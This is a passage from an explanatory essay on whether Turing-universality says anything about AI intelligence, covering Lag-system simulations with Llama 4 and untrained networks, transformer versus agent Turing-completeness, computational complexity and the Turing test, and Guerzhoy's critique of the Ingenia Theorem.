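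If every rule added exactly one symbol, the string would never get longer, because each step also deletes one. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that such a system has only the power of a linear-bounded automaton. A few rules therefore add two symbols when the head reaches the end of the string and needs another blank square. This change makes the system Turing-equivalent.

Lewandowski and colleagues converted U15,2 into a Lag system with 1,857 rules and 249 symbols. Each symbol combines a tape symbol, the machine's state if the head is at that position, and any mark used to move the head. All but 14 rules add a single symbol.

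### Making Llama 4 follow the rules

A language model can simulate this Lag system if it gives the right output for every rule. Lewandowski and colleagues first got this result with one of Google's Gemini models, but Google retired the model, so nobody could check it. They then repeated the work with a version of Meta's Llama 4, whose weights anyone can download.

They represented each of the 249 symbols by a pair of tokens and put all the rules in a system prompt, a fixed set of instructions that comes before every input. An automated search revised the prompt by trial and error, using the rules that the model had got wrong. With the final prompt, Llama 4 followed all 1,857 rules. The researchers turned off random sampling, so the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Each step depends only on the two symbols at the front of the string, so checking every rule once is enough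 to prove that a computation of any length will be correct.

This proof works only if the model applies the rules perfectly. If it made a random mistake once in every 10,000 steps on average, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error.

At each step, Llama 4 receives only the prompt and two symbols, so it never has access to the whole computation. In this it is much like Turing's clerk who forgets the work between sittings. The model only needs to find the matching rule in its prompt and copy the output, which requires no insight into the program being simulated.

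### Untrained networks

In the next experiment, Lewandowski and colleagues removed the prompt and replaced the trained model with small neural networks whose random connection strengths they never changed. They trained only a codebook, which assigns each of the 249 symbols a list of numbers as its code. The network receives the codes for two symbols, and software rounds its output to the nearest code in the book. Two other networks adjusted the codes until the random network gave the right output for every rule.

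A much simpler device shows how this can work. Suppose it adds two digits and keeps only the last digit of the sum, and somebody wants it to follow the rules PP → P, PQ → Q, QP → Q and QQ → P. Most ways of assigning digits to P and Q would fail, but the device follows all four rules if P is 0 and Q is 5. For example, QQ gives P because 5 + 5 is 10, which ends in 0. The person has found codes that suit what the device already does, without changing the device.

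The researchers tried three kinds of network with 30 random starting points. One used attention, the mechanism in transformers that gives some tokens more weight than others. Another was recurrent, carrying information forward from one input to the next, and the third adjusted part of itself as it read. Every run succeeded when the codes had 64 numbers each, some after about 1,000 rounds of training the codebook.

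An untrained network cannot answer a question or write a sentence. If it is still as universal as Llama 4 under this kind of decoding, universality cannot be what separates a capable model from a useless one. Rule 110 and the tiny universal Turing machines already showed that universality requires little machinery, but untrained networks are a closer comparison because networks of the same general kinds become capable with training.

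Schuurmans and colleagues also proved that a 4-gram model, which has no neural network and uses a table of short sequences to predict the next symbol from the previous three, can simulate any Turing machine if it may add two symbols at a time. This creates a difficulty for Hassabis, who counts a system as general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable. A 4-gram model can run any program that someone encodes for it, but it can learn from data only which symbols tend to follow which. Being able to simulate any Turing machine therefore does not show that a language model meets his standard.

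### Programmability

Lewandowski and colleagues agree that training does not make a model universal, but argue that it improves the model's *programmability*, meaning how easy it is to find a prompt that produces the desired behaviour. People can give a trained model instructions in English, but they must search for suitable codes before they can use an untrained one. Programmability depends on the user, since a model trained on English is more programmable for someone who knows English.

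On this view, further training shifts the work of finding a good prompt from the user to the model. A model trained on human feedback can respond well to a request that would otherwise need careful wording. Models trained to reason before answering do more of this work, because they generate text that helps direct their later steps.

Lewandowski and colleagues also conclude that failures at planning or logic do not show that language models have inherent computational limits. Because some prompt exists for every computable behaviour, they attribute such failures, in principle, to not having found the right prompt. This is correct about what the system can compute, but the same explanation would apply to an untrained network. The right prompt might also contain a complete planning program for U15,2, which the model would run by looking up one rule at a time, and few people would say that the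 model itself had planned anything. As Cui and colleagues point out, a Turing-complete model may still be unable to acquire a solution, apply it to new cases or use it reliably.

A model's programmability also depends on what it learned in training. A twenty-word request might contain a few hundred bits of information, which is too little to determine a program that takes 100,000 bits to specify. If a model writes such a program in response, most of the missing information must come from its training. Training has therefore given the model much of the knowledge and skill that people have in mind when they call it intelligent. In terms of Turing's original argument, the trained weights are a large part of the program that a universal machine would need.

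### Whether the codebook does the work

In the experiment with untrained networks, the codebook arguably performed the computation, rather than the random network. The random network contained no information about U15,2, while the codebook was trained using every rule. Choosing one of 249 symbols takes about 8 bits, so the rules' outputs amount to at most about 15,000 bits. The codebook has 249 codes of 64 numbers each, or nearly 16,000 numbers, which is more than enough to store that information. An ordinary language model also has a table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, and developers normally train that table too. In that sense, the system as a whole was not completely untrained.

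This is an example of Demski's worry in *Turing-Complete vs Turing-Universal* that the translation between two systems can hide computation. With the digits of π and Putnam's rock, the translator has to do more work as the problem gets harder or the run gets longer.

The codebook is different because it is finite and stays the same throughout the computation. It assigns each symbol the same code wherever it appears, whatever program the system is running. The computation may last for billions of steps or never end, and the program may be one that nobody had written when the researchers trained the codebook. The codebook has only 249 entries, so it cannot contain the results of all those computations. One reader of Demski's post suggested that a translation method should not itself be Turing-complete, and a table that handles one symbol at a time easily meets that condition.

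The codebook determines which rules the network follows, but it does not carry out the computation in advance. In the example with digits, choosing 0 and 5 takes some thought, but the device still has to do every addition. The network's contribution is also modest, because it gives a fixed response to each pair of symbols, which a table of 1,857 rules could do too. The system can compute without limit only because the string can grow and software keeps moving the window along it. Universality is a property of the whole system, and almost any component that can follow the rules could replace the network.

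### A transformer by itself and an agent with tools

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer with fixed, finite precision is not Turing-complete, even if it can write out intermediate steps before answering. This looks like the opposite of the result Lewandowski and colleagues had announced eight months earlier.

The transformer in this proof reads the whole input at once, however long it is. The proof concerns tasks in which repeating part of the input always changes the answer, such as the sums 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1. A transformer may have to spread its attention more thinly over a longer input. If it gave equal weight to 20,001 tokens and rounded each weight to four decimal places, every weight would become zero. Rounding also causes the numbers that represent token positions to repeat eventually. Beyond a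 certain length, the transformer therefore cannot distinguish all the sums, so it must get some of them wrong.

Unlimited precision would not completely solve the problem. Qiao and colleagues show that the effect of changing one token fades towards zero as the input gets longer. As a result, on many tasks, including arithmetic, the transformer cannot always prefer the right token by a fixed margin, however small. They leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision could be Turing-complete if no fixed margin is required.

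They also proved that an agent built from finite-precision transformers can simulate any Turing machine. The agent has a memory and a few simple tools for finding, copying and replacing text. Each cycle carries out one step of the Turing machine. First, a transformer reads the whole memory to check whether the machine has reached its halting state. If it hasn't, a tool copies a short piece of the memory, another transformer processes that piece, and a tool writes the result back. The memory can become long, but the first transformer only has to check for the halting state, and the second only receives a short piece. The tools are the same for every Turing machine, and a single transformer can do both jobs.

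Qiao and colleagues tested whether this division of labour helps in practice by giving three language models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations. Each model first answered in a single response. It then worked as an agent, choosing one operation at a time and calculating the result, while software stored the shortened expression. For 15/5 + 19/3, the agent replaced 15/5 with 3, worked out 19/3 as a fraction, and added the two to get 28/3.

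On expressions with 30 operations, the agent was more accurate than the single response by 23 percentage points with Llama3.1-8B, 18 points with Qwen3-8B and 35 points with GLM4.5-air.

| Result for GLM4.5-air | Single response | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.92% | 83.38% |
| Mathematical errors | 341 | 126 |
| Answers cut off or in the wrong format | 11 | 90 |

The agent made far fewer mathematical mistakes but broke the required format more often. On short expressions, it sometimes only matched a single response or did worse, because each additional call to the model can introduce an error. An expression with 30 operations takes 60 calls. If each call were right 99.5 per cent of the time, all 60 would be right only about 74 per cent of the time.

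These results are evidence that splitting up a long calculation can help, but they do not test the theorems, which concern inputs of unlimited length. The agent also had a higher token limit. It could use 512 tokens in each call, or up to 30,720 for 30 operations, while a single response could contain at most 1,024. Few of GLM4.5-air's single responses failed because they were cut off or badly formatted, so the smaller limit probably does not fully explain its mistakes. The best models available in September 2026 were also well ahead of all three tested, and might have handled 30 operations in one response.

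### Why both results can hold

Qiao and colleagues' single transformer has to take in an input of any length by itself. In the experiments by Lewandowski and colleagues, the network receives only two symbols at a time, and software maintains the rest of the string. This setup is more like Qiao and colleagues' agent than their single transformer.

Cui and colleagues show how much depends on the software. They keep the transformer fixed, with a limited window and limited precision, and change only how the system handles text that does not fit in the window. The table combines their results with those of the other papers.

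| System | Where it keeps a long text | Computational power |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with only its window | Nowhere | Finite automaton |
| Transformer that replaces old text with a summary | In a summary of limited length | At most a finite automaton |
| Transformer that reads from the front of a string and adds one symbol at a time | In the string, which cannot get longer | Linear-bounded automaton |
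| The same arrangement, adding one or two symbols at a time | In the string, which can get longer | Turing machine |
| Transformer or agent with an external memory | In the memory | Turing machine |
| Fixed-precision transformer that reads everything at once | In the input to the transformer | Less than a Turing machine |

Programming tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can summarise earlier text when the context window fills up. With no other memory, such a system could not reliably check whether two long strings were identical. If a summary can contain at most 100 tokens, for example, there are more strings of 101 tokens than possible summaries, so at least two different strings must have the same summary. The system cannot distinguish them once it has discarded the originals. In practice, these tools can also save files, so they do not depend on summaries alone.

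Cui and colleagues also warn against giving the surrounding software too much power, because if it can run Python, the whole system is Turing-complete whatever the transformer does. Anyone who claims that a language model is universal therefore needs to specify what the software may do. Lewandowski and colleagues allow their software only to move the window and add the model's output to the string, so the software alone does not make their system Turing-complete.

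The remaining disagreement is mostly about what counts as the model. Lewandowski and colleagues treat the growing string as part of decoding, and so describe the language model as universal, whereas Cui and colleagues treat the string and the software that manages it as a separate part of the system. The same choice arises with Turing's clerk, who is universal only with unlimited paper.

Language models can do much of what they do without a growing string or an external memory. The conversations in Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing tests were short enough to fit in a model's context window, so GPT-4.5 could pass the tests with no more computational power than a very large finite automaton.

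## How limits of time and memory separate computability from intelligence

The definition of Turing-equivalence assumes unlimited time and memory, so equivalent systems can differ in speed without limit. Suppose a universal machine is modified to wait one step before its first instruction, two before its second, four before its third, and so on. It still computes the same functions, but it needs about 10^30 steps to carry out 100 instructions. A robot controlled by this machine could not cross a road in any useful amount of time, whatever the machine could eventually compute.

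### Polynomial and exponential growth

Nearly every problem people want to solve is computable, and the important question is usually whether anyone can solve it in a reasonable time. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) expects this question to matter more to philosophy than computability has.

Complexity theory studies how the time and memory that a problem requires grow with its size, *n*. Growth is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of *n*. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method, for example, takes about *n*² steps. Growth is exponential if adding one to *n* multiplies the work by a constant factor greater than one. A set of *n* on/off switches has 2^*n* possible settings, so each extra switch doubles the work of trying them all. At a billion steps a second, the times compare as follows.

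| Size, *n* | *n*² steps | 2^*n* steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more switches in the same time.

A problem is tractable if the time and memory needed to solve it grow moderately, which usually means polynomially. This rule is rough, and Aaronson points out that an algorithm that takes *n*^10,000 steps is polynomial but useless, while one that takes 1.00000001^*n* steps is exponential but often fast. The rule is useful because it rarely depends on the choice of machine. For example, the Lag system that Schuurmans and colleagues designed to imitate a Turing machine is much slower than the original, but the slowdown is only polynomial, so any problem that is tractable for the Turing machine is also tractable for the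 Lag system.

Some problems, such as very large Sudoku puzzles, have a fast way to check a solution but no known fast way to find one. Problems whose solutions can be checked quickly form the class NP, and a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that no such method exists, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, was still unproved in June 2026, when the blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) asked whether AI might change that. Proving that a problem is NP-hard is therefore not enough to show that it is intractable, unless this conjecture or a similar one is true.

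### A table of every reply

Ned Block's imaginary machine passes a conversation test by storing a sensible reply to everything the judge might say. Suppose the judge types 100 words in total, from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible sequences of words, and the table needs about that many entries, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Even if only ten words made sense at each point, the table would still need 10^100 entries.

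Each extra word makes the full table 10,000 times larger, so the memory it needs grows exponentially. But the table is finite, so a finite automaton could in principle store it. Aaronson concludes that computability theory cannot rule out a computer passing a test of limited length. He uses this argument against Penrose, who had replied that a computer might give the right answers by chance, without understanding them. Aaronson thinks that with this reply, Penrose stops looking for a task that people can do and computers cannot, and appeals instead to what is inside the computer.

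Someone who still believes that no computer could pass the Turing test has to claim that the time, memory or program length needed grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so that nothing much better than a lookup table is possible. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this in 2011, and thought that even if it were true, nobody could hope to prove it with existing mathematics.

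Language models are now strong evidence that a program can pass a Turing test while being vastly smaller than a lookup table of replies to everything the judge might say. A table covering only 20 words from the judge would need as many entries as there are atoms in the universe, yet language models have passed tests lasting five and fifteen minutes. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which is too small to hold even a table for four words. These tests do not establish how the necessary resources grow in much longer conversations.

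### Whether efficiency makes the difference

Several writers have used the table's size to answer Searle's Chinese room argument. They think the room seems mindless because people picture something like a lookup table. A compact program could not store a reply to everything, so it would have to represent ideas, learn and reason. On this view, efficiency may distinguish an intelligent system from the table. Aaronson finds the idea extremely interesting but is reluctant to accept it, because it implies that two systems could behave identically while only the one that used a reasonable amount of time and memory had a mind.

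Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, defend a similar distinction with an example from school arithmetic. A child multiplies 771 by 81 by memorising a small table of single-digit products and using a procedure to combine them. A huge table could give the answer at once, but Šekrst and Skansi say that it "computes" and does not really "solve" the problem. This choice of words adds little by itself, but the example suggests a better reason to value efficiency. A table of every three-digit number times every two-digit number has 81,000 entries and is no help with a four-digit number, while the child's procedure works for numbers of any length.

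Efficiency is not sufficient for intelligence, since a pocket calculator multiplies efficiently. It may not be the essential feature either. If a compact program is intelligent because it represents ideas and reasons about them, then efficiency is only a sign of those processes, and an inefficient program that reasoned in the same way should also count as intelligent. Using growth rates to judge conversation is also a problem, because they describe what happens as problems get larger without limit, whereas human conversations have a limited length. Aaronson acknowledges this and doubts that it makes sense to extend the Turing test to arbitrarily long conversations.

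Complexity does not refute the Chinese room argument either. Šekrst and Skansi endorse Ian Parberry's objection that the room is impossible because a person could not use an exponentially large table. However, Searle's instructions could be an efficient program instead. If that program took a trillion steps to produce each word, a man doing one step a second would need about 32,000 years per word. The room would then fail a Turing test in practice, but Searle could reply that working faster would not help the man understand Chinese.

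Efficiency is more closely connected to intelligence in problem-solving. People can sometimes recognise that a particular problem is easy, although Aaronson sees no reason to think that they can solve NP-hard problems quickly in general, and computers are better at factoring large numbers. Anyone can see that 1,001 pigeons will not fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. If somebody writes the same puzzle as a long list of logical conditions, large classes of algorithms provably take exponential time to show that it has no solution. They try one arrangement after another because they cannot use the fact that there are more pigeons than holes. Much of intelligence may consist of finding such shortcuts, which fits Newell and Simon's view that intelligence is largely the ability to search well.

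### The claim that human-like AI is intractable to learn

Even if an efficient program for human-like intelligence exists, finding it might take impossibly long. Aaronson credits this suggestion to the mathematician Gil Kalai. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved something similar for programs that learn from data. They accept that human thought is a form of computation and allow that it may be tractable, but claim that no method can learn to approximate it in a realistic time.

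They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working in ideal conditions. Dr Ingenia can collect any number of examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task, which van Rooij and colleagues call "AI-by-Learning", is to find a program *A*, no longer than a set limit, such that

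Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

where

- *s* is a situation, described in at most *n* bits;
- *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those that a person might display in situation *s*;
- |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the chance that a randomly chosen behaviour is human-like;
- ε(*n*) is a margin that may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some power of *n*.

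If a person might do two of eight possible things in each situation, random choice succeeds 25 per cent of the time. The program must beat chance by 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of bits in a situation, so with 100-bit situations it needs to succeed only 26 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia also doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt, as long as the chance of finding one is not negligible.

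The proof connects this task to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The data are bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program gets every label right, or no short program does more than negligibly better than guessing. The problem is to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that no tractable method can decide this if standard conjectures hold.

1. Suppose there is a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
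2. Give it the labelled strings from any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method will very probably have found one that beats chance. If no short program can beat chance, it will not have found one.
5. The test therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning.

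Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude that a human-like system is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades, and that any AI built in that time will be at best a "decoy". They extend the conclusion to individual abilities such as language and reasoning, because people can use these in an unlimited range of situations. They argue that when a system seems human-like, its testers have not been critical enough.

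### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy, who also questioned whether people can run every program in their heads, argues that the proof substitutes one problem for another. AI-by-Learning is supposed to be about human behaviour, but the labelled strings in Perfect-vs-Chance need not have anything to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on those strings. For example, the labels might come from a cryptographic hash function, whose output looks random.

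The proof works if the method has to succeed on data from any source. But then AI-by-Learning is the problem of learning every efficiently computable pattern from examples, and theorists have known since the 1980s that no tractable method can do this. Van Rooij and colleagues do restrict the data to sources that a computer can sample in polynomial time, but Guerzhoy replies that some of these sources produce strings no person would, such as ungrammatical nonsense.

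Guerzhoy shows that something must be wrong with the proof by replacing human behaviour with the task of labelling the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. No step of the proof changes, so it would imply that learning to label these photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The proof would also imply that learning to tell light images from dark ones is intractable, although that task is trivial.

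The underlying mistake is to infer that a particular problem is hard because it belongs to a class that is hard in general. The satisfiability problem, for instance, is to make each of many variables true or false so that they meet a list of conditions. This is NP-hard in general, but a fast method exists if each condition involves at most two variables. Similarly, human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and what they see has regular patterns.

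Van Rooij and colleagues say that their result is a lower limit on the real difficulty, because they gave Dr Ingenia perfect data and an easy target. Guerzhoy points out that they also made the task harder by requiring success on data unrelated to people, so the result is not a lower limit. This objection defeats the theorem as a claim about human-like AI, but it does not prove that a machine can learn human behaviour, and Guerzhoy does not say that it does.

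Existing systems also contradict the conclusion that every AI must fail to meet the theorem's low standard. If the possible behaviours are all sequences of 100 words, a random choice will almost certainly be gibberish that no person would write. Language models easily do better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that performance will collapse in more complex situations, but they would need evidence about those situations, which the theorem does not supply.

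### The theorem in psychology

Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published an answer to Guerzhoy. In 2026, two of them, van Rooij and Guest, used the theorem in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* to warn psychologists against using AI in place of human participants in experiments. They state that the earlier paper showed that training human-level AI is intractable, and that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. They do not discuss Guerzhoy's objection. Their preprint said that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human behaviour reliably, while the published version says only that they cannot "realistically" do so across all domains. Van Rooij was less cautious in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, saying that technology companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition.

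Their advice not to treat a language model as a theory of the mind, however well it imitates people, is sound even without the theorem. A system that predicts what people will do might not explain why they do it. Similarly, people used tables to predict the tides long before they knew that the moon's gravity causes them.

### What a sound proof would need

A proof that human-level AI is intractable would need an exact definition of human-level AI. Van Rooij and colleagues claim to cover both human-like and human-level systems, but AI-by-Learning only requires behaviour that a person might display. A machine could do all paid work as well as people do, but in ways no person would, and a theorem about imitating people would not rule it out.

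The proof would then have to show that the target itself is hard to learn, not just that some data are. Guerzhoy considers doing this by finding a part of human behaviour that no machine can learn. For example, a person could encrypt messages with a one-time pad, a secret random key used only once, and nobody without the key could learn to predict the result. But other people could not predict it either, so a machine's failure would not be evidence about its intelligence, and the proof would need an unlearnable behaviour that matters.

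It would also have to cover learning methods whose built-in assumptions suit human behaviour. The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out such methods, because it concerns performance averaged over all possible problems. The network that learned ImageNet had built-in assumptions suited to images, and no one has proved that equally suitable assumptions for general intelligence cannot exist.

Even a correct proof of exponential growth might have no practical importance, since an exponential method can be fast on small problems. To rule out AGI in practice, the proof would need to include estimates of the time and data required for situations as complex as those people face. It would also have to cover other ways of training. AI-by-Learning provides only examples of human behaviour, but a system can also learn by trying things and checking the results, as when it writes a proof and a computer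 verifies it.

The existence of people also poses a problem for claims of this kind. Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that a physical process on Earth has already produced organisms with human-level language. If producing them is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour, so its success would not refute a theorem that is only about learning from such examples. It does count against the broader claim that no feasible process can produce a human-level mind, unless life on Earth was extraordinarily lucky.
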